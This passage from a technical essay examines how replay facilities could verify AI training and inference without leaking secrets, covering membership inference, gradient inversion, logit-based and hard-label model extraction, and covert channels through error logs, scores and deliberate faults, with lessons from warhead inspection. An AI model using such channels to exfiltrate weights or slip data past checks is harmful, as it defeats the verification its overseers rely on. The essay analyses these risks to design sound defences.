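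Estimates of how much exact methods reduce throughput vary widely. Cankaya estimates a loss of about 20% from software that makes results independent of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for an early version of such software and about 34% for a later one. Two other papers from 2026 report identical results across different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports them for a model's matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* reports them on CPUs and GPUs using only integers.

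Software whose rounding does not depend on batch size would protect the prover, because neither the record nor the results would reveal how busy its servers are. But a verifier may want to know the batch size, since a prover could hide forbidden work by adding undeclared texts to a batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require provers to use software whose rounding depends on properties such as batch size. The rounding differences could then give the verifier evidence of undeclared work, but they could also reveal how busy the prover's servers are.

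Exact checks are also less tolerant of honest mistakes. A single wrong software version makes every later value slightly different, and the check fails just as it would for a false declaration. A verifier would most want to see the errors at that point, because someone has to find the cause.

### Rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues get exact agreement in another way, by having the prover log how it rounded. The prover trains with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Two GPUs usually round to the same value, but occasionally their 64-bit results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and round to different values. The prover therefore logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for each value, and the party repeating the work follows the log where the two might disagree. This removed all differences between the three GPU types in training ResNet-50, an image network with 23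 million weights, and in fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

The log was 105 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 22 megabytes for GPT-2. Almost all of it was unnecessary. For GPT-2, the replay used an average of about 21 of the roughly 92 million entries logged per step. Coarser rounding removed the need for any corrections in these two tests.

In a replay facility, the prover would bring the log into the room, where it need not reveal anything to the verifier. If the verifier kept a copy, the log's length alone would reveal the combined size of the layers' outputs multiplied by the batch size, because the log has one entry for each value a layer produces. The entries would look random to someone without the weights and the data. But a verifier who guessed both could replay the computation and compare the result with millions of entries, which would confirm a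 correct guess with near certainty.

### Checks on generated text

When the facility checks how customers used a finished model, it compares words instead of weights. Models choose words partly at random, which would normally make two runs differ completely. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this by recording the random seed. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The program adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest sum. A verifier with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so only rounding can change the choice. If the prover declared token t and the replay prefers token r, the error is

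δ = (ℓᵣ + T gᵣ) − (ℓₜ + T gₜ)

The logged error for a token is zero when the provider's token matches the replayed one. Karvonen and colleagues tested three public models with 8 to 30 billion weights, on about a million tokens for each set-up, and more than 98% of the tokens matched. Averaging the error over 300 tokens revealed almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the 30-billion-weight model, the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, were hidden by the noise between two types of GPU that both ran the model as claimed.

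A log of these errors would be mostly zeros. If 2% of the tokens in an 8,000-token reply differ on replay, the log has about 160 nonzero entries, and their positions alone could carry up to 1,100 bits. These are places where two words were almost equally likely, so a verifier who has neither the text nor the model could learn little from them. However, a hostile machine in the room could choose the positions and use them as a covert channel.

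In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information a thief could hide in such differences by encoding the weights in ordinary replies from the prover's own servers. They counted the tokens that the check would accept at each position, which limits how much information the choice among them can carry. They tested models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 real user prompts. For the largest model, the check cut the information a thief could send by more than 99.5%, so a theft that took one day would take more than 200 days. (They give the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.) They assume that the checking server is honest, but a prover cannot assume this of a machine from the verifier.

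Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive check that compares activations, the numbers a model passes between its layers. The activations for one token may be 4,096 numbers or more, so the prover multiplies them by a random matrix that both sides know and sends the result, which may be only 8 or 32 numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit compression.

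They did not study what these fingerprints reveal, because their verifier already has the model and the text. A verifier with neither would get 32 equations for 4,096 unknowns, far too few to recover the activations. But the method works because random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the facility used the same matrix for every reply, a verifier could tell which replies are similar and might spot a customer who keeps asking about one subject.

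The leak would be worse for conversations with a public model. An attacker could calculate the fingerprint of every possible next token, about 128,000 for a Llama model, keep the closest match and move on to the next position. I expect this would recover much of the text, since the fingerprint is precise enough to detect a change in rounding, but nobody seems to have tried it. The hardest of the reported tests needed 7.25 bytes per token. At that size, 3,000 checks on 8,000-token replies would release 174 megabytes, compared with 375 bytes for 3,000 verdicts.

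### Loss values and membership tests

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a low loss means a good prediction. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other text. A membership inference attack uses this difference to infer whether a particular document was in the training data.

The loss alone is a poor guide, because some documents are easy for any model to predict. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and records its loss in each. It then asks how much likelier the target model's loss is under the first group than under the second:

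Λ = p(loss | document included) / p(loss | document left out)

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to test how well an attacker can tell whether a document was in the training data. They used 128 reference models for each attack. They measured success as the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing. When each model saw its data once, as is common in large runs, the best result was 0.699 and the largest model's was 0.553. Training a 44-million-weight model with two passes over half as much data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the result from 0.620 to 0.744.

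*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier studies had overstated LiRA's success. The attack's precision falls well below the near-perfect figures reported earlier when developers prevent overfitting and few of the candidate documents are in the training data. It is also impractical against a frontier model, because the attacker would have to train 128 copies of the model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) aims to avoid this problem with a test that needs no reference models.

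These results are reassuring about single documents but much less so about collections. If the scores follow bell curves and the attacker's errors on different documents are independent, a score of 0.553 means that the curves for documents in and outside the training data are only 0.19 standard deviations apart. Averaged over 1,000 documents from one agency, either all in the training data or all outside it, the gap grows to about six standard deviations, which is almost always enough to tell whether they were included. The errors would not be fully independent in practice, so the real gap would be smaller.

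A replay facility could also offer a better test than any of these, because it holds the model from just before and just after it trained on a particular batch. A drop in a document's loss between the two may show directly that the document was in the batch. Arun and colleagues describe a verification scheme, Proof-of-Training-Data, that uses this effect by querying checkpoints to see whether the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that models always memorise this data. Where the scheme works, a verifier who can choose which documents to test can use it as a membership test.

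How much the losses reveal depends on how the facility reports them. An average over a batch of a million tokens reveals almost nothing about one document, although a series of averages shows how fast the model learned, which a competitor would like to know. A list of losses for each token reveals far more. Words that are hard for one language model to predict are usually hard for others, so a verifier could run a suspected document through a public model and check whether the losses peak in the same places. The verifier would need neither reference models nor access to the secret model.

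### Rebuilding text from gradients

Gradients reveal more than losses because they contain the inputs in a mixed form. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The gradient for that matrix is

∂L/∂W = Σₜ dₜ xₜᵀ

The gradient of a linear layer's weights is the sum of dₜxₜᵀ over the tokens in the batch, where xₜ is the layer's input for token t and dₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for that token. Each row of the weight gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the input has dimensions, these rows span only a subspace of the input space. The embedding of a word in the batch lies in that subspace, and the embedding of any other word almost certainly doesn't, so an attacker can test every word in the vocabulary. The DAGER attack (2024) uses this principle, and *TIGER* (2026) builds on it by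 searching for embeddings close to the subspace.

Earlier gradient inversion attacks started with random text and adjusted it until its gradient matched the observed one. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes how they grew out of methods for images, which worked poorly on text because words are discrete. Later versions used a second language model to favour plausible sentences.

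Large batches are the main protection against recovering text from gradients, because the gradient adds up the contributions of all the texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) weakens this protection by treating the text as a sparse signal, since each batch contains few of the possible words, and by using the way attention layers divide their work among heads. The attack did much better than earlier ones on long texts in batches of 16 and still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

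The largest training runs may process a million tokens per step, far more than in these experiments. At that size the inputs span the whole space, so the simple test accepts every word. Information limits alone don't rule out recovery, since a million tokens contain about 17 million bits and the gradient of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in 32-bit numbers can carry 537 million. These attacks were also developed for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and exchange gradients, so the attacker has the model. A verifier usually doesn't, so it lacks the embeddings needed to test words unless the prover started from a public model.

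An error log could remove the protection that a large batch gives each document. Suppose the verifier's machine deliberately leaves one document out of the batch and the prover uses plain gradient descent, which subtracts a multiple of the average gradient from the weights. The difference between the declared and replayed weights after one step is then that document's gradient, multiplied by a constant, plus rounding noise. This gives the attacker the equivalent of a batch of one, which is the easiest case to attack. Most developers use optimisers that rescale the gradients, which would distort the signal, and a long segment would distort it further. I know of no test of this attack, but it is a strong reason not to release a full error log, particularly after a failed check.

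### Hidden width from output probabilities

A language model's last step multiplies its final activations h by a matrix U to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, ℓ = Uh. If h has d numbers (the model's hidden width) and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, U has 128,000 rows and d columns. Every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns, so an attacker who stacks more than d lists into a table and calculates its rank, the number of independent rows, gets d.

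In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used public interfaces to recover the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for under $20. They found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that copying its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

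A replay facility that logged full scores would make it easy to recover the space spanned by the columns of U, the model's final weight matrix. For a model with a width d of 4,096, a little over half of one 8,000-token reply would be enough. Logging only the errors in the scores would protect U less than it seems, because the difference between two lists of scores from the same model is also a combination of U's d columns. Rounding in the last step adds noise that might hide the pattern, but errors from earlier layers pass through U and may well be larger. Karvonen and colleagues describe an existing check, LOGIC, that sends the verifier the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at some positions. This leaves out most of each list of scores, which makes the calculation much harder.

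The attack reveals one number about the architecture and one of the model's dozens of layers. It takes only modestly more resources on larger models, so size protects a model less against this attack than against membership tests or gradient attacks.

### Four reports on the same segment

The table compares four things the facility could release after it replays one segment of a 70-billion-weight model and the check passes. The last column gives the number of checks a hostile machine would need to leak one page of training settings (24,000 bits) if it could set the released number freely.

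| Release | Size | What an honest replay reveals | Checks to leak the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in every weight, 32 bits each | 280 gigabytes | The number of weights, the rough size of many of them, and clues to the prover's chips and software | 1 |
| Largest error, 32 bits | 4 bytes | Clues to the largest weights and the stage of training | 750 |
| Total distance, rounded to one of 16 values | 4 bits | A weaker clue to the stage of training or the equipment | 6,000 |
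| Pass or fail | 1 bit | That the error was below the threshold | 24,000 |

A full log of errors can leak a lot of data even if every error is tiny. If a machine could choose the last bit of each weight in a model with 70 billion weights, one log would carry 70 gigabits, an eighth of the model's size at 8 bits per weight. The largest error takes little data to log, but a machine can manipulate it by changing a single weight. Rounding the total distance limits how much each check can leak.

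In tests by Su and colleagues, the accept-or-reject decision was enough to guard against provers who cheat just below the threshold, so an honest verifier did not need to see the size of the error. The attackers knew the percentile thresholds and kept every deviation within them, but none succeeded in changing the behaviour of language, image or diffusion models as intended.

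## What pass or fail answers reveal when checks are repeated

A pass or fail verdict reveals at most one bit, but how much a long series of verdicts reveals depends on what the verifier may choose. If the two sides have fixed the test and the verifier chooses only which committed segment to check, an honest prover passes almost every time, so the verdicts reveal little. If the verifier may also choose the program that examines the data, it can make a "fail" indicate any fact about the data it wants to know. Cankaya's design would let the verifier send in new screening programs at any time, which makes cheating harder but also lets a hostile verifier use the verdicts to learn about the data.

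### When only the segment varies

Suppose an honest prover goes through 3,000 checks with the same tolerance test, and 1% of them fail because of rounding differences. The verifier sees about 30 failures and can estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. That is usually enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 1.5%, but not from 1.1%.

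The failure rate may depend on the prover's hardware and training settings. In the tests by Su and colleagues, the worst rate, 1.1%, was 20 times the average, 0.055%. A verifier that had itself measured the rates of many chips and settings could look for the closest match to the prover's rate. This leak is small because the number of failures has only 3,001 possible values, so it carries at most 11.6 bits. Chance variation reduces that to about five bits.

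The verifier learns more if it sees which checks failed. With 250 checks a month, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% would show up as about 12 failures a month instead of two or three, and the verifier could work out roughly when the prover changed its equipment. The facility could prevent this by releasing only a yearly total, but the verifier would then find out about a violation months later.

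The threshold has to be fixed as well. If the verifier could set a new threshold for each check, it could replay one segment repeatedly and narrow down the size of the error, which the pass or fail answer was supposed to hide. Each verdict would halve the remaining range, so ten verdicts would locate the error to within a thousandth of the original range.

### When the verifier writes the test

Cankaya wants screening to be programmable for two reasons. First, rules about what people may use AI for require judgement, and no fixed program captures them well. Second, a cheater can study a fixed program and learn to avoid it. If the verifier can recheck old records with newer software, the cheater has to anticipate methods that do not exist yet.

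A hostile verifier could learn the weights one bit at a time by submitting a program that fails a check whenever the first bit of the first weight is 1, then one that does the same for the second bit, and so on. It could also narrow down the learning rate by repeatedly testing whether the rate is above a chosen value.

The prover would notice a program this crude. A program that looks for banned uses is harder to inspect, because it probably contains a trained classifier or a language model. Reading its millions of weights would not show whether it also reacts to the name of a particular customer. Cankaya lists finding such hidden triggers as an open problem for the models under inspection, and an inspecting model could contain them too.

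### Copying a network from its labels

Limiting the form of the questions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Cryptographers have shown that an attacker who submits inputs to a small, secret neural network and sees only the labels it returns, such as "dog" or "cat", may be able to recover nearly all of its weights.

The attacks work on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input, so the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces. The boundary bends where a neuron switches. An attack proceeds roughly as follows:

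1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and keeps testing the midpoint between them, which leads to a point on the boundary.
2. Further searches nearby show which way the flat piece of boundary tilts.
3. The attacker moves along the piece until it bends. The tilts on either side of the bend contain information about the neuron that switches there.
4. After collecting many bends, the attacker groups those that belong to the same neuron and calculates its weights, up to a common scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it.
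5. The attacker determines the sign and moves on to the next layer.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented the first attack of this kind in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. It took several hours on a single processor core to extract a network with 100,000 parameters, but its running time grew exponentially. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) presented a method whose running time grew much more slowly, and reported extracting nearly a million parameters from an image network.

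Later work raised doubts about both the attack's running time and its demonstration. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They got around some of these cases by recovering the missing weights from the next layer. They later pointed out that Carlini's group had tested trained networks by reading some internal values directly, which an outside attacker could not do.

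Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, then carried out what they believe is the first complete attack on trained deep networks of this type using only labels. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified small pictures of digits or clothing. The main advance was a more efficient way to find the signs. The older method needed 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron and many extra queries, while the new one uses about 50 bends that the attacker has already collected. It recovered every neuron except those off for at least 99% of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals for 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

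The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter. A verifier who could write its own programs would need only 32 answers to read a 32-bit weight, or about 430,000 for the whole network. Restricting the verifier to labels multiplies the number of queries needed by about 12,000. At a million answers a day, extracting a smaller network would take 15 years, and extracting a larger one would take 290.

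Large language models are very different from these targets. The attack requires a fully connected ReLU network, a known architecture, high-precision arithmetic and the freedom to submit any list of numbers as input. Language models use attention layers, often calculate with 16-bit numbers, and accept only tokens. A verifier in a replay facility usually can't submit inputs, because it picks from records the prover has already committed. The experiments are good evidence that one-word answers don't guarantee secrecy, but very weak evidence that anyone could extract a large model this way.

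### Questions in plain language

Rowstron's auditing tool lets the verifier ask a language model any question about private files, which gives the verifier almost as much freedom as writing its own programs. A filter outside the model passes only the four permitted answers, so a verifier that tricks the model with a cleverly worded question still gets at most two bits from the answer.

Rowstron's tests suggest that his budget of 40 questions is tight even for an honest verifier. He had the tool audit its own code with six broad questions, such as whether the code implements what the paper describes. The verifier, also an AI system, split each one into five to ten narrower questions. The full audit needed more than 40 questions, so it would not fit into one session.

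When Rowstron gave the verifier the wrong paper for each of 21 published code projects, it correctly concluded every time that the code did not match. But 18 of its 63 answers to three general questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, also changed, even though the code was the same. Rowstron attributes these changes to borderline cases. A screening program for banned uses would also face borderline cases, so its false-alarm rate could be far above the 1% assumed for the tolerance test. Rowstron used a commercial model outside the protected hardware, which he only emulated, so the tests are better evidence about accuracy than about leakage.

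The tool also writes a log of every question, the files the auditor read and its reasons, encrypted so that only the prover can read it. The prover can search the log for a series of questions whose answers together reveal a secret. It will find them only after the answers have gone out, but it can then refuse another session.

That safeguard is not available when the verifier also wants to keep its questions secret. Many evaluators do, because a developer who sees a test can train a model to pass it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test a secret model with secret prompts. The two sides load the model and the prompts into protected hardware, which runs code only after both sides have approved it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the software checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send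 data out.

Trask and colleagues ran a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. An earlier pilot by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions. The new trial is much closer to the situation of a replay facility because each side had something valuable to protect. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

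The approved list stops hidden code from opening a connection, but the code can still control the result. If the agreed output is a score, a few lines of ordinary arithmetic can encode a secret in its last digits. Even a correctly computed score on 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible values and can carry about 10 bits. An evaluator who can run the test twice can also work out how the model did on a single prompt by comparing the score on all 1,000 prompts with the score on the other 999, even though both scores are averages.

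In the pilot, the model's replies left the protected hardware, not just a score, because AVERI's staff judged the replies themselves. This matters little for a model that the public can already use, but it would matter a great deal if customers' conversations were exposed this way. Trask and colleagues also admit that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, since the model relies on proprietary parts, and that Google's own services helped to verify the hardware. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but a rival government probably would not.

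### Deliberate faults

A verifier can also learn from the absence of an answer. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, showed that an attacker can learn bits of a smart card's secret key even if the card guards against tampering by checking each result and withholding it when something has gone wrong. The attacker only needs to see whether the card still gives a correct answer after a disturbance. Suppose a card always carries out a certain multiplication but uses the result only if a key bit is 1. An attacker disturbs that multiplication, perhaps with a brief drop in voltage. The card still answers correctly if the bit is 0 and withholds the answer if it is 1.

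A similar attack, which nobody seems to have tried, could work on a replay of a mixture-of-experts model. If an attacker corrupted the weights of one expert and the replay still passed, the model probably made little or no use of that expert on the text, and earlier experiments linked the choice of experts to the subject of a text. The attack would work much better on a check of one conversation than on a check of a training step with a million tokens, which would use nearly every expert.

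Keren and Polian (2019), in *A comment on information leakage from robust code-based checkers detecting fault attacks*, calculated how much an attacker learns from a checker that guards a cipher. In their example, nine extra bits protect a 64-bit key. Each fault gives the attacker 0.26 bits on average, and the checker misses about one fault in 256. Learning four bits would take 16 faults, and the chance that the checker misses all of them is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. They conclude that the defender will notice the attack long before it reveals much.

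This conclusion does not apply well to a replay facility, for three reasons. After an alarm, a cipher's owner can make everything the attacker has learned useless by changing the key, but a developer cannot replace a trained model. An alarm on a smart card is also strong evidence of an attack, whereas a computer in a replay room may fail without one. Finally, Keren and Polian's attacker injects faults without knowing the secret. Almost any key would set off the alarm, so by their formula it reveals only about 0.006 bits. A verifier's computer in the replay room can read the secret first and break down only if a certain bit is 1, so its breakdown reveals a whole bit.

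Cankaya leaves the agreed limit on faults open, but a simple calculation shows what it would depend on. Suppose that genuine breakdowns block one check in 1,000, so that 3,000 checks produce three on average. If the two sides tolerate eight, honest machines will exceed the limit by bad luck only about 0.4% of the time. A hostile machine that can choose which checks to block, up to eight, can send about 77 bits. If breakdowns blocked only one check in 10,000, a limit of two would give the same 0.4% risk of a false accusation, and the machine could send only about 22 bits. Reliable equipment therefore reduces leakage as well as downtime, and the two sides could measure its breakdown rate on dummy data before they set the limit.

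Two other measures hide faults instead of counting them. First, the facility could secretly repeat a blocked check and release the verdict at the usual time. This hides a single fault, but a machine that blocks every attempt can still send its message. The second measure comes from cipher design. In *Infective Computation and Dummy Rounds*, Gierlichs, Schmidt and Tunstall protect a cipher by scrambling its output after a fault, which makes the output useless to the attacker. They avoid checking before output because a check inevitably reveals whether a fault took effect. A replay facility could imitate this by releasing a random verdict whenever its machines disagreed, but about half of all faults would then look like evidence that the prover had cheated.

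### What happens after a failed check

A "fail" can lead the prover to reveal far more than one bit, because the verifier will want to know the reason. A failed check looks much the same whether the prover lied, a stray particle flipped a bit in memory, or the screening software misjudged a borderline case. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigative steps, to be followed until they know whether the cause was a technical error or malice. He does not specify the steps. He warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame every failure on the equipment, and that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. His example of the second danger is the confident but mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

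The record of an 8,000-token conversation can contain up to 136,000 bits, at 17 bits per token. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 3,000 checks would lead to 30 investigations. If each investigation ended with an inspector reading a record of that length, the investigations could disclose about 500 kilobytes in total, over a thousand times as much as the verdicts.

A hostile verifier has more to gain from making checks fail than from decoding the pass or fail answers. If it can choose the screening program, it can make the conversations it wants to read fail the check, then demand to see them as part of the investigation.

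The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on the order of the steps. They could first repeat the check on spare machines, which discloses almost nothing and would clear up most hardware faults. The prover could then examine the record and explain the failure, perhaps to a third party. An encrypted log like Rowstron's would help, since the prover could open it to show how the machine reached its verdict. Hashes signed during the audit would prevent the prover from changing the log afterwards. Inspectors would see the record only as a last resort. This order gives a guilty prover more time to prepare an excuse, although the commitment stops it from changing the record.

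### What the defences cost in detection

Limiting the number of answers works against every kind of leak through verdicts, but it also limits what an honest verifier can find. If the 40 answers in Rowstron's budget were spent on random checks, they would catch a 0.1% rate of false records only 4% of the time. They would have a 95% chance of catching a violation only if at least 7% of the records were false. The budget therefore suits questions about a single body of code much better than spot checks on millions of records. The limit also has to cover all verifiers together, because several allied governments could pool their answers.

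Cankaya suggests that a simple, secure device could check that both sides have signed a program before the facility runs it. The signatures have to cover the program's settings as well. Otherwise, the verifier could use a harmless program that searches for a phrase to get unlimited answers, by entering any phrase it likes.

The drawback is that the prover sees the test. This matters less for records the prover has already committed, because it can't change them to suit the test. But it can change its future behaviour, so each signed program becomes less useful against later cheating. The prover could also refuse to sign any program that would expose it. An agreement would need rules for which programs the prover has to accept, and perhaps an arbiter who can read a disputed one.

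**One verdict for many segments.** Combining 3,000 checks into one verdict does not weaken detection if honest records never fail. If they sometimes do, the facility has to tolerate some failures, which can include false records. The table shows the effect when the two sides accept a 1% chance that an honest prover fails the combined check.

| False-alarm rate of one check | Failures tolerated in 3,000 checks | Share of false records caught with 95% probability |
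|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.055% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 43 | 0.9% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined verdict is only about a ninth as sensitive as it would be without false alarms. Separate verdicts would let the verifier investigate each of the 30 or so failures and restore the lost sensitivity, but the investigations would reveal much more than the verdicts. A lower false-alarm rate would therefore help both sides a lot, and the exact replays described in the previous section are one way to get it.

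When a combined check fails, the facility can search for the cause without releasing all the individual results. It tests half of the records, then half of whichever half contains the failure, and so on. Finding a single false record among 3,000 takes 12 more verdicts, so the verifier identifies it after 13 verdicts in total.

Random errors in the verdicts give little protection when the verifier can repeat its questions. If each verdict is right 73% of the time, as in the earlier example of differential privacy, the majority of 21 answers to the same question is right about 99% of the time. The facility could store its answer and give the same one every time, but a verifier that writes its own programs can ask the same thing in a slightly different way. Noise is therefore useful only if the number of answers is also limited.

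Noise in individual verdicts also works poorly in investigations, because 27% of honest checks would fail and each failure would need an explanation. Adding noise to the count behind a combined verdict avoids both problems, because it creates few false alarms and the verifier gets only one answer. It does require the extra checks calculated earlier.

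## What warhead inspectors learned from building sealed instruments

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. A disarmament inspector may want proof that a sealed container holds a real warhead, while the warhead's owner (the host) has to keep the design secret. Teams in several countries built instruments that measure the warhead and show the inspector only a yes or a no. In trials these instruments told warhead types apart reliably, but neither side found a convincing way to confirm that the electronics did only what the other side claimed. Physicists later designed measurements that give the inspector no information when the warhead is genuine but can reveal a good deal when it isn't.

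### Hiding a measurement behind a yes or no

The plutonium and uranium in a warhead emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the surrounding materials absorb some of them. The spectrum, a count of gamma rays at each energy, therefore depends on what the weapon contains and how its parts fit together. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) prints the spectrum of a Soviet weapon with more than two dozen identifiable peaks. Governments keep such spectra secret, so inspectors need an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that processes the spectrum and releases only an agreed result.

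Inspectors can test whether an object has certain attributes, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or compare its spectrum with a template recorded from a reference warhead. The Council considers template tests much harder to fool, because a host could build cheap dummies that have all the listed attributes. The tolerance test in a replay is a template test, since it compares a new result with a recorded one.

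Templates work only if the reference warhead is genuine, and the Council calls ensuring this the most fundamental challenge. It prefers to let inspectors pick the reference themselves, ideally from weapons on active duty. Replay has a simpler remedy, in which the prover hands over hashes of its checkpoints before it knows which ones the verifier will challenge.

### CIVET, a computer built for inspection

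Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET) in 1988. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a germanium detector, which records a detailed spectrum, connected to a computer built on a single circuit board. The computer has no operating system and displays only a go or no-go result.

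All of the board's memory is on four removable cards. One holds the program, one holds the host's template, and one serves as working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The inspector supplies the fourth, a security card with up to eight check bits for every 16-bit word of the program. The board compares each word with its check bits before running it and halts if they disagree. With eight check bits, a random change to one word would go undetected one time in 256, so the board would almost certainly halt on a long altered program.

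Both sides could also examine the hardware. The maker's drawings of the main processor were available, down to the patterns of its metal layers. For other chips, Vanier and colleagues suggest picking samples at random from a large batch and taking them apart. A host would probably have to rig many chips to get one installed, which would risk discovery. The method fails if examination doesn't reveal the rigging, which is Cankaya's objection to inspecting advanced processors.

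Russian specialists worked with the Brookhaven team to look for weaknesses in CIVET, a computer designed for inspection. They worried about memory chips disguised as capacitors, hidden transmitters, and a radioactive label on the object that would trigger a false answer. Some countermeasures were simple, such as switching the unit off and checking for remaining voltage to find a concealed battery. But the specialists could not fully check the code, because CIVET used commercial software libraries and compilers for which they had no description.

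### TRIS and its trials

Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) ranks protecting the host's secrets above convincing the inspector, and concludes that the host must supply the equipment. The inspector therefore has to trust a machine provided by the party under inspection.

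TRIS contains two computers in a welded stainless steel case. The "red" one handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one interacts with the operator through a small keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in it. The red computer can send only whole numbers, each of which makes the black one display a message stored in advance. Three longer items can cross the plate, including a hash of the red computer's software, but only before the red computer has measured an object or read any secret data.

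The design also limits several side channels. The steel case reduces radio emission, a battery supplies the power, and each measurement lasts a fixed time. To check for tampering, an inspector scans the case for about ten minutes with a device that detects holes and recognises the random crystal patterns in its welds.

The inspector checks the software by typing in a numerical key. Both computers hash the key together with their software, and the inspector compares the results with those from an identical unit known to be correct. A rigged computer with a clean copy of the software in hidden memory could hash that copy and give the expected answer, a weakness that Seager and colleagues don't discuss.

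To compare an object with its template, TRIS sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands and calculates

χ²ᵣ = (1/ν) Σᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the count in band i, tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ² is the expected variance, and ν is the number of independent comparisons. The score should be about 1 if the two objects are the same type, and TRIS accepts anything below 4. The designers increase the variance to allow for small differences between genuine warheads, just as a replay threshold has to allow for rounding. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) count 16 bands and call it remarkable that so few numbers are enough.

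The table shows scores from tests at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, as the National Research Council reports them.

| Warhead measured | Template A | Template B | Template C | Template D | Template E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.8 | 92 | 32 | 7.7 | 42 |
| Type B | 496 | 0.8 | 140 | 336 | 491 |
| Type C | 63 | 43 | 0.9 | 34 | 128 |
| Type D | 11 | 102 | 26 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Type E | 55 | 174 | 86 | 31 | 1.0 |

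Every warhead matched its own template and no other, with a wide gap between the highest match score (1.0) and the lowest mismatch score (7.7). From the scores, an inspector could also learn that types A and D are fairly similar and that type B is unlike the others. An inspector who saw only "no" would not learn this, which is a good reason for a replay facility to withhold the scores behind its verdicts.

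In the trials, the instrument couldn't distinguish components with very similar designs, and Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, reports that identifying individual weapons was very difficult. This limit hardly matters to an inspector who counts warheads, but it would matter in a replay check, because a prover could break a rule with a model that differs only slightly from the declared one. Tewell also notes that choosing a tolerance requires many measurements of both matching and non-matching items.

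### Why both sides distrust the electronics

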